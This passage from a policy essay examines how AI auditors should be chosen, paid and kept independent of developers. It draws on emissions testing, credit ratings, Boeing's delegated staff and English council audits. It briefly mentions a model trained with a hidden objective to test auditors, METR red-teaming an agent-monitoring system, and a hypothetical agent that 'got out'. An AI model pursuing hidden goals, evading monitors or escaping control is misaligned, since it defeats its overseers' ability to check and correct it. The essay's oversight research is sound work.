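Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would have more power than auditors, since they could impose requirements and collect fines, but the argument for competition is much the same. They doubt that governments can write technical rules fast enough or build new tools for checking AI, and they want investors and engineers to have a reason to do this work. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition for bias. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks panels of people to judge individual cases. Each country licenses the regulators whose approach it trusts. A single state inspectorate would probably try only one of these approaches.

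Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and promotes it to American lawmakers, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER bill. It praises the bill for setting one public standard, licensing competing organisations that can "sharpen their methods", and letting government revoke a licence when an organisation's work proves unreliable. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. Hadfield's CV (2026) lists her as a senior adviser to Fathom and a part-time visiting researcher at Google. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, she and Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, write that some tasks belong to government alone.

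Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that no developer will want an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but a developer might also avoid an IVO known for finding problems. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies compete with the ordinary legal system as well as with each other. A developer could then leave a strict body for a lenient rival or opt out of private oversight altogether.

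### What the government has to see

The model works only if government can tell whether a private regulator has done good work. Hadfield and Clark suggest that for self-driving cars, officials could compare accident rates among the companies that each regulator oversees. For biological weapons, where there are no such figures, they propose a panel of experts to judge whether a testing firm's work "warrants high confidence" that an AI model can't be manipulated into helping terrorists. This is sensible, but the panel would have to inspect the firm's methods, because it can't count the attacks the firm prevented.

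It would take a long time to identify a lax auditor by its clients' disasters. Suppose each of a careful auditor's clients has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and each of a lax auditor's clients has a 2% chance. If each auditor has four clients, the chance of going ten years without a disaster is 67% for the careful auditor and 45% for the lax one.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other conditions. There must be enough AI companies to keep several regulators in business, the regulators must not collude, and companies must be able to switch between them fairly easily. Government must also pay for proper oversight and be willing to revoke licences. They cite the credit rating agencies, which the law shielded from liability and no government body formally supervised before the 2008 financial crisis. The FRONTIER bill would supervise IVOs, but it would also shield them from most lawsuits.

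*Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes that government can make every AI company use a private regulator. It leaves open whether new regulators would appear or existing institutions would divide up the market.

Easy switching is the most troubling of these conditions. It lets a developer move to a faster auditor, but also to a more lenient one.

### Emissions tests in New York

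New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. In these tests, the inspector reads fault codes from the car's computer, so a garage can cheat by erasing them beforehand.

Garages that inspect cars have good reason to please their customers. Owners whose cars failed inspection were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and servicing and repairing one car can be worth more than $2,000 a year.

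About 93% of cars passed. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after Bennett and colleagues allowed for differences in the cars and neighbourhoods. So with one more rival nearby, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

Bennett and colleagues checked whether garages in crowded areas had higher pass rates because they learned tricks from each other, rather than because they competed. They looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities did not rise with the number of nearby garages. The effect of competition was stronger for cars whose results are easier to manipulate, and very weak for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

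Each additional rival makes a garage only slightly more lenient. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, so a garage with no competitors nearby might still cheat. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition made garages more lenient even though they could lose their licences, and a state inspector can judge an emissions test far more easily than an AI audit.

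New York also fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't attract customers by charging less, so leniency was one of the few advantages they could offer. A flat fee for AI audits could also encourage leniency if developers still chose their auditors. The Gujarat experiment combined a flat fee with random assignment of auditors.

Competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones, probably because the new garages had few regular customers. A regulator that wants to attract new AI auditors should therefore check their first audits especially closely.

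### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Competition might do less harm in credit ratings than in emissions tests. A car owner only needs to pass the test, but a company that pays for a credit rating also needs investors to believe the rating. An AI developer may similarly want the public to believe its audit.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. In the typical industry, their smaller rival Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch's share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this difference to test how the two older agencies responded.

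The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with an average rise of 0.19 steps in their ratings, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and accounted for its finances, the rise shrank to the equivalent of about one company in nine moving up a step, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

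The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. In industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer. Where Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the rating agencies' concern for their reputations. An agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it for years, and a new rival reduces those profits. They don't think companies were simply shopping for better ratings, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid.

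Concealment pays when q × V > p × L. More competition would reduce V, because Calder would earn less from Northgate, and L, because Calder would have less profit from other clients to lose if it were caught. These two effects could roughly cancel out, but q would rise because Northgate could replace Calder more easily.

Other researchers have reached a different result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also presents evidence that regulatory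 pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

Becker and Milbourn themselves cite two cases in which competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered that market, and competition helped among stock analysts too. But investors indirectly pay stock analysts and soon find out whether their forecasts were right, whereas developers pay AI auditors and nobody may ever find out whether a clean report was deserved. The evidence from credit ratings is mixed, so the emissions study is the stronger reason to worry about letting developers choose their auditors.

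### Auditor shopping

Competition can help a developer get a favourable report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate, and each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing them. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the safeguards is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer can try the auditors in turn until one does, and keep the other reports private.

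Auditors rarely make mistakes independently, because they read the same research and may use the same tests. The table assumes each auditor still has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that all the auditors rely on one shared judgement; otherwise, they judge independently.

| Rule | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
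| Northgate needs one pass from two auditors | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Northgate needs one pass from five auditors | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| Northgate needs both of two auditors to pass it | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Northgate needs all five auditors to pass it | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

A common standard can make shopping for auditors less useful, because the next auditor will probably reach the same conclusion as the last. It can also make each auditor more accurate. If it cut each auditor's error rate to 10% but left their mistakes independent, Northgate would have a 41% chance of getting a wrongful pass from at least one of five auditors. But if the standard omitted a danger, every auditor who followed it would miss that danger.

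Having several auditors helps if the developer can't choose which reports count. A regulator could assign two auditors to the riskiest models and investigate whenever they disagreed. Requiring five auditors to all pass a developer would be excessive, because if each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe developer, at least one would do so 41% of the time.

Northgate could easily afford five audits. It could also shop for an auditor more cheaply by asking several how they would treat an awkward finding or by giving them small trial projects.

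There is some evidence from financial audit that companies shop for favourable opinions. Clive Lennox (2000) used data on British listed companies to estimate what opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing its auditor. He estimated that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often, which suggests that they kept or replaced auditors partly to avoid them.

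A law could make it harder for developers to shop for auditors by requiring both parties to register every safety audit with the regulator before it starts. If a developer ended an audit early, the auditor would have to send the regulator its findings so far. The rule should also cover trial projects, or developers would avoid it by calling their audits trials. The FRONTIER bill would already stop a developer from hiding a finished report by an independent verification organization (IVO), but not from choosing a different IVO for its next audit.

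### Too few auditors

Having very few auditors creates the opposite problem. If no other auditor could take over Calder's work, the regulator would be reluctant to revoke its licence, and Calder would know this.

A few firms have dominated large-company financial audit for decades. GAO reported in 2008 that four firms audited 98% of American listed companies with revenues above $1 billion. A fifth large firm, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its business. Also in 2005, KPMG admitted wrongdoing over tax shelters and agreed to pay $456 million, and prosecutors did not take it to trial. Many observers thought prosecutors were partly afraid of leaving only three large firms.

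AI auditing is starting with far fewer people, and no American government has yet licensed or designated an IVO. In an opinion article in The Korea Times, the two founders of AIQA Global, an AI assurance company, write that developers will have to choose between two kinds of auditor when Illinois begins to require audits. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules but have not yet added expertise in frontier models to that work. Specialist evaluators understand the models but mostly test them rather than audit companies, and many have research relationships with the developers. The founders have a commercial interest in the new profession, but their description fits what is known about the field.

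Suppose twelve developers are spread evenly among the auditors. With three auditors, revoking one licence would give the other two four more developers to share, or 50% more work each. With six auditors, the remaining five would each have 20% more work. The disruption could be worse if auditors specialise. If only one of the six could competently test for biological dangers, the regulator could not easily revoke its licence. GAO's yearly reports under the FRONTIER bill should therefore count how many IVOs can do each kind of test.

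A regulator needs penalties that it can use without closing an auditor down, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients, or suspension of the individuals responsible. It could also require each auditor to keep files that a successor could use, and pay a public testing body to keep enough staff to cover for an auditor that fails. The public body would also help if an auditor chose to leave, as several firms did when they withdrew from auditing English councils.

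Another approach is to accept a monopoly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to insure a few major AI developers against catastrophic risks. Northgate could not then play one insurer off against another. An insurer has a reason to check carefully because it has to pay when something goes wrong, but a monopoly auditor would have no such reason unless the law created one. The regulator could also hardly threaten to replace it.

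### Limiting the developer's choice

Having the regulator assign auditors is the most direct remedy for auditor shopping. A legislature that lets developers choose their auditors can still reduce how much they benefit from the choice.

Public notice of auditor changes would reveal some suspicious ones. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must tell the SEC within four business days and disclose any significant disagreements with the old auditor over the last two years. The departing auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Many notices reveal little, because the company doesn't have to give a reason for the change.

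An AI law should require both sides to give a reason for the auditor's departure, and require the departing auditor to hand over its open questions to its successor. Calder's successor would then learn about tickets 42 and 43 on its first day. The public notice could leave out details that would help an attacker, but the regulator should receive everything.

EU law also bars a company from dismissing its financial auditor over a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedures. A similar rule for AI would forbid Northgate to dismiss Calder for asking to see the tickets. Northgate could still wait for the contract to expire, so the rule works best with a fixed five-year term. Northgate would then choose an auditor twice in ten years instead of ten times.

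Rotation ends the relationship after a set period. The EU generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer. For AI, the main benefit of rotation would be that Calder knows another auditor will eventually examine the same systems and may discover anything Calder concealed, which raises p. Calder would also have less future income to protect as its term ran out.

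However, a new auditor has much to learn. Italy has required rotation since the 1970s, and Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that audit quality there was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Rotation would also work poorly if there were only two or three AI auditors. Each could expect to review the others' work and have its own reviewed by them, as clients moved between them, so they might all be lenient about one another's mistakes. A five-year limit with some overlap between the old and new auditors seems reasonable for the largest developers, but only once there are enough auditors to rotate.

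### Rewarding better methods

Government can keep the benefits of competition if it rewards auditors for finding problems and doesn't let developers reward them for missing any. One way is to test auditors on models whose problems are already known. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

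A regulator could run similar tests every year. It might give each auditor a model with a planted flaw, or a set of company records with an incident removed, and publish how often each auditor found the problem. It would then assign more audits to the best performers, but cap each auditor's share so that others could stay in business. Auditors would have a reason to invest in better tools, as Hadfield and Clark want, and developers would have no say in which auditors got the work.

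A common standard should set the danger threshold, the minimum checks and the form of the report, so that an auditor can't win clients by using an easier definition of safety. Auditors should remain free to add other methods. They should have to share a new method with the regulator, perhaps after a year or two in which only the inventor could profit from it, because the public gains little if only one auditor can find a certain kind of danger.

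Auditors would learn to look for the kinds of flaws that the regulator plants. The regulator would have to change the tests often, keep them secret, and include some models with no flaws so that an auditor couldn't score well by reporting a flaw every time. It should also penalise an auditor that does well on these tests but whose real audits prove much less reliable when a second team repeats them.

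## Other ties between auditors and developers

Suppose a regulator assigns the auditor Calder to the developer Northgate by random draw and pays Calder from a pooled fund. One of Calder's analysts has just left Northgate and still owns shares in it, and another hopes to work there next year. One of Calder's donors has invested in a rival developer, and Calder's researchers need free use of Northgate's models. Any of these ties could affect which tests Calder runs, how it words its findings, and whether or when it publishes them.

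### Changing sides

AI auditors and AI developers recruit the same people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know where a company keeps its logs and which explanations to doubt. But they may trust their old colleagues too easily, or avoid testing a safeguard they helped to build. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason to be lenient, which would probably show in the wording of the report.

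Research on credit rating agencies is mixed on how the hope of a later job affects people's work. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) found that analysts who left to join a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they moved, but did not seem to have inflated their ratings of other companies. Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired were more accurate than their colleagues, even on securities that their future employers had underwritten, apparently because the banks wanted skilled people. An AI developer might likewise want to hire the auditor who found its worst bug, but perhaps not if the auditor had also reported the bug to the state.

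In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Audit teams recorded fewer violations if a member had audited the factory before, if they had less experience or training, if they were all men, or if the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit. The study counts recorded violations, so it can't show how many each team missed. Still, familiarity with a site seems to make auditors more lenient, and inexperience seems to make them less effective, which suggests a problem for anyone writing rules about auditors' backgrounds. The study measured experience of auditing, so it does not show whether a factory's former employees would audit it well.

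#### How AB 1405 changed

California's legislators weakened the rules on changing jobs before they passed AB 1405, the law that will set up registration for AI auditors. The table compares the enacted text with the bill as it stood in March 2026, taken from *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Question | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
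| May an auditor negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit? | No rule | No |
| May an auditor take a job with the auditee afterwards? | Only after 12 months | Yes, once she has finished her part in the audit |
| May a former employee audit the company? | Only after 12 months | Yes, but only after 12 months if her old job materially involved the subject of the audit |
| May the auditor have a financial interest in the auditee, apart from its fee? | No | Yes, unless the interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
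| May the auditor disclose the auditee's confidential information? | Only in listed cases | No rule |

The enacted law is stricter in one respect. It bans an auditor from discussing a job with the developer during the audit, while the earlier version only banned her from accepting one. However, a Calder analyst could now finish her work on Northgate on Friday and apply for a job there on Monday. She can't make a deal during the audit, but she can still write her findings with a future job application in mind.

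Amendments in April 2025 added the rule on former employees, which the Assembly's privacy committee said would keep conflicts of interest out of audits. BSA (2025), a software trade body whose members include OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, opposed the bill that August. It argued that AI auditing was immature and lacked the resources for the audits lawmakers wanted. BSA did not mention the 12-month job ban in its letter, but a shortage of auditors is the best argument against such a ban.

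#### What a job ban costs

Barring auditors from joining developers they have audited restricts them more than barring them from auditing a former employer. Suppose an engineer leaves Northgate, a developer, to join Calder, an auditor. If she can't audit Northgate for a year, she can still audit the other eleven large developers. But if she audits three developers in her first year, she can't join any of them for 12 months afterwards. If those three are among only five developers she would want to work for, she has lost more than half her options. Since developers can usually pay far more than a nonprofit evaluator, she might decide never to become an auditor.

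The earlier version of AB 1405 also had to override California's law against non-compete agreements, which protects people's freedom to change jobs. US rules for financial audits put the burden on companies instead. An audit firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the previous year. The person can still take the job, but the company must find another auditor. Because there are so few AI auditors, a company might use such a rule to get rid of a strict auditor by hiring one of its staff, so the regulator would need to approve the change of auditor.

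Credit rating agencies follow a less strict rule. Since 2010, American law has required them to review an analyst's recent work on a company if she leaves to join it. An AI law could let auditors change jobs freely but require a second team to redo any work they did on the new employer's audits in the previous year. This would cost money, but no expert would have to stay out of work. Calder's analyst would also know that somebody would check her findings on Northgate if she moved there.

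Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers, but accept that long ones could exclude too many experts. They suggest that recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, without leading the audit. A company could evade this rule by appointing a lead auditor who leaves all the real work to the subcontractor. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would make that riskier for her.

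### Shares and donations

Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, often because they used to work there. If an auditor owned $2 million of Northgate shares and her report reduced the company's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000. She would also have a reason to delay the report until she had sold her shares.

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise not to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. A former employee who kept that promise could hardly have published an unfavourable audit of OpenAI. After the report, the company dropped the terms and said it would not enforce them.

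Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning equity in the company they audit, and require the rest of the team to disclose any they hold. They limit the ban to lead auditors because a wider one might leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice, and anyone with a pension may own a little of a publicly traded developer through an index fund.

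Under their rule, somebody who owns shares in Northgate could still profit by being too harsh on its rivals. A ban on owning shares in any frontier developer would remove this conflict, but at first it would exclude even more former insiders. A legislature could reduce the number excluded by requiring developers to let former employees sell their shares when they join an auditor.

Illinois relies on disclosure. According to an Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, each audit report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and how the audit firm manages them. The requirement doesn't disqualify anyone, and it lets readers discount a finding if they distrust its author. But a reader who learns that an auditor owns shares in the developer still cannot tell whether she softened the report.

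Evaluators' donors can also have stakes in developers. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He is also a main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has made grants to the evaluators SecureBio and Apollo Research. He has reportedly moved a large part of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to reduce the conflict, and there is no sign that the stake influenced either evaluator. Donors have the most influence over which dangers evaluators study, because a team funded to study biology but not cybersecurity will mostly test for biological dangers.

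SecureBio's policy is to disclose any money it takes. Evaluators could go further and refuse donations from anyone with a stake in a frontier developer, but many of the people who care most about AI risk made their money in technology. Without their donations, evaluators would have smaller budgets and might depend even more on developers for free computing.

### Other business with the developer

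In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic had already announced, in December 2025, a joint group to sell AI services to large companies and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on Anthropic. But the people who sell the joint group's services would not welcome a report from Faculty that Claude was unsafe.

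Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this condition depends on whether a partnership important to one division makes it "dependent". A stricter rule would bar an auditor and its parent company from selling services to the auditee or reselling its products. This would exclude some large consulting and accounting firms, which employ many of the staff that AI auditing is short of.

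An auditor may also end up judging its own advice. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. This work was useful and would presumably help METR understand the system in later reviews. But if METR had also designed the repairs, it would have had a reason to choose tests that the repaired system could pass.

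AB 1405 sensibly bans auditors from auditing their own work but lets them recommend fixes. According to CalMatters' copy of the law, an auditor may not audit anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee. This is slightly inconvenient for developers, who have to hire someone else to build the fixes.

### Access and the right to publish

Evaluators that take no money from developers still need access to their models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's earlier statement that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and free computing credits, without any formal arrangement. Early access also helps an evaluator recruit staff and raise money, because an evaluator that sees a model two weeks before release can publish on release day, when attention is highest. If the developer can refuse access next time, the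 evaluator has a reason to hold back a bad finding until after the release, or to leave it out.

Bauer-Kahan thinks evaluators' contracts with developers can create a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio quotes her asking, "what are you avoiding saying in order to continue to gain access and contracts?" The evaluators who spoke to her did not admit to hiding any danger, but their caution could still lead them to soften a report's wording.

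A contract can control publication more directly. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and answers, but Epoch's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. By then OpenAI had publicised o3's high score on the test. Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose OpenAI's involvement. The score may have been fair, but readers could not take the relationship into account because they did not know about it.

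Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in most industries, but an AI company's secrets often overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk, such as its training methods. Developers can also influence a report without removing facts. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main conclusions remained.

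The earlier version of AB 1405 would have made confidentiality a legal duty. An auditor could have disclosed a client's confidential information with the client's written consent, under a subpoena or in reply to an official inquiry, among other exceptions. But the auditor could not have taken that information to a regulator unprompted unless another law specifically allowed it. The enacted law leaves confidentiality to the contract, so a California auditor can negotiate better terms, though the developer has little reason to agree to them.

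In June 2026 Anthropic proposed terms that a law could impose. Evaluators would have to protect confidential details, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. A legislature should add a deadline for the developer's comments, so that the developer can't delay a report until after a release. Like a duty to report, these terms need to be paired with a legal right of access, or developers might share less.

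### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for months, with access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this arrangement and said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI pledged to match the commitment and promised evaluators "editorial independence".

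Two people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control and were worried that embedded staff might take secrets to a rival. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position in some of its talks. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

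On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to embed a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

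Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive less information but, like METR, could publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's own policy is that developers can't remove unfavourable findings, but Anthropic could still keep those findings from being published by refusing to approve the report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

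OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators in October. According to one of Reuters' sources, the developers and evaluators had discussed two ways to protect secrets. Developers' employees could watch the embedded teams, or evaluators embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time. Being watched would make it much harder for Northgate's engineer to talk about "the time the agent got out". Working for only one developer at a time would make evaluators more dependent on that company and tie up scarce experts. On 14 October METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

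METR also protects Anthropic's secrets by keeping the embedded team's work even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This seems better than having Anthropic's staff watch the team, but it means few outsiders can notice if its six members gradually come to see things as Anthropic does.

Embedding would have helped Calder a great deal. An analyst with standing access to Northgate's ticketing system could have read tickets 42 and 43 the day they were filed, before anyone could leave them out of a release file. She would also have known the engineers well enough to notice when they were unusually quiet.

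An embedded evaluator would spend every day among the developer's staff. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't remove them, yet they can still become too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review by the finance professor David Beim, who found that its examiners had often been reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised. American law makes some senior examiners wait a year after leaving their post before they can join a bank they supervised, and regulators rotate the people in charge. Embedded AI evaluators probably need the same rules, even though each new evaluator would take months to learn the systems.

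### Boeing's delegated staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than embedding and let Boeing's own employees check aircraft designs on its behalf. An FAA office of around 45 people supervised about 1,500 of these employees. They knew the aircraft intimately and could examine a design long before an outsider would have understood it. The FAA could not quickly have hired enough engineers to replace them. But Boeing chose, paid and managed them.

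The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A House of Representatives committee investigated the crashes, and its 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

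The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the delegated employees knew about this because they worked closely with the company, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

Congress kept the system but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for this work and assign FAA advisers to them. Managers who interfere with the work face civil penalties, and manufacturers may not stop the people doing it from talking directly to the FAA. The Act also restricts what the FAA can delegate on new safety-critical features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These changes require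 more FAA staff and can slow certification.

They also did not remove the pressure entirely. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities to interfere with delegated staff, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine who is laid off first.

METR employs the members of its team at Anthropic, and Anthropic doesn't set their pay, so the team is better protected than Boeing's staff in this respect. The team is weaker in another respect, because Boeing's staff worked on behalf of a regulator that could refuse to certify a plane. METR can warn the public, but no official has to act on the warning, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

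A law on embedded evaluators should therefore borrow two of the 2020 reforms. It should guarantee evaluators a direct line to the regulator that the developer can't monitor, and penalise managers who obstruct them. It should also prevent a developer from removing an evaluator without the regulator's consent. Developers might respond by withholding more of their secrets from evaluators, so the law would need to list the few kinds of information they may withhold. If Northgate wanted to keep a model's architecture from the embedded team, for example, it could ask the regulator to appoint one cleared specialist to examine it.

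## English local government as a working example

English councils already have private auditors with legal duties to the public. The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 lets the accountancy firms that audit councils demand documents, question staff and issue reports that the council must publish. For most councils, a central body chooses the firm and sets its fee, which is fairly close to the system of assigned auditors that worked in Gujarat. Yet auditors seldom use their strongest power, and by 2023 they were finishing almost no audits on time.

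### Duties and powers under the 2014 Act

Besides checking the accounts, a council's auditor must satisfy itself that the council has proper arrangements for spending money economically, efficiently and effectively. To do this, it has to look at how the council makes decisions, including risky ones that have not yet affected the figures. In effect, the auditor has a duty to investigate, limited to the council's use of resources.

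The auditor must also consider whether to make a "public interest report" on anything that comes to its notice during the audit. It can issue the report at once, must send it to the council and the Secretary of State, the minister responsible for local government, and may send it to anyone else it thinks fit. The council must put the report on its website as soon as practicable and give every councillor a copy. Within a month, unless the auditor allows longer, the full council must meet and decide what to do, so its leaders can't settle the matter among themselves. Calder's contract with Northgate did not allow any of these steps.

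However, the auditor only has to *consider* making a report, and it complies even if it decides not to make one. Parliament evidently chose to give council auditors this discretion, because the same Act imposes a duty to report on auditors of health service bodies. An auditor that believes such a body has decided, or is about to decide, to spend money unlawfully must refer the matter to the Secretary of State as soon as reasonably practicable.

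The auditor can charge the council for the reasonable cost of deciding whether to report, even if no report follows. This offsets the main weakness of a flat fee.

A council's auditor has strong rights of access. It may inspect, copy and take away any document it thinks necessary, and check the computers that hold those documents. It can also require current and former councillors and staff to meet it and explain themselves. With these powers, Calder could have copied tickets 42 and 43 and summoned the engineer. Obstructing the auditor is an offence, but the maximum fine is £1,000 plus £20 for each further day the offence continues, which would be too small to deter a frontier developer.

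Residents can also inspect the invoices and contracts behind the accounts, apart from personal information and most commercial secrets. Registered voters can question the auditor and object in writing, asking for a public interest report or for a court ruling that an item in the accounts is unlawful. The auditor may reject an objection as frivolous or too expensive to consider, but not on grounds of expense if it might disclose serious concerns about how the council is run. A voter can appeal to a court if the auditor refuses to seek a ruling, but the Act provides no such appeal if the auditor refuses to issue a public interest report.

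The auditor can ask a court to rule that an item in the accounts is unlawful, or ask the High Court to review a council decision that would affect the accounts. Court action and objections both take time. Firms resolved only 24% of objections within the six months cited in their code of practice, according to PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report for the 2023/24 audits* (2025).

### Nottingham's energy company

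Nottingham City Council set up Robin Hood Energy in 2015 as a not-for-profit supplier to reduce fuel poverty in the city. The company lost more than £34 million, according to Local Government Lawyer. In October 2019 the energy regulator demanded that it pay £9.5 million within the month, and the company needed the council's money to survive.

The council's auditor, Grant Thornton, issued a public interest report in August 2020. The auditor concluded that the council had not understood the risks of the energy business and had supervised the company badly. It made 13 recommendations, including an urgent assessment of the company's future and a review of the use of councillors as company directors. The council met online on 27 August to respond, and My Nottingham News told residents how to watch. In September the council announced that it would sell the customers to British Gas and close the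 company.

The Act's procedure worked quickly once it started. But by then the company had been trading for five years and its cash crisis was public knowledge, so the report mostly explained a known failure.

### Croydon's finances

Grant Thornton issued a report on the London borough of Croydon on 23 October 2020. The council had borrowed heavily, partly to lend to its own housing company, and had very small reserves. The auditor accused it of "corporate blindness" to its financial position and made 20 recommendations. Hamida Ali, who had become leader the day before, apologised, and the council accepted every recommendation, according to Croydon Council's *New council leader apologises and pledges swift and decisive action*.

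Nineteen days after the report, the council's finance chief issued a section 114 notice, which declares that a council is likely to spend more than it has and stops most new spending. In a second report, issued in January 2022, Grant Thornton found that the former chief executive, two finance chiefs and the council's chief legal officer had failed in their statutory duties. All four had left by then (Ford, 2022).

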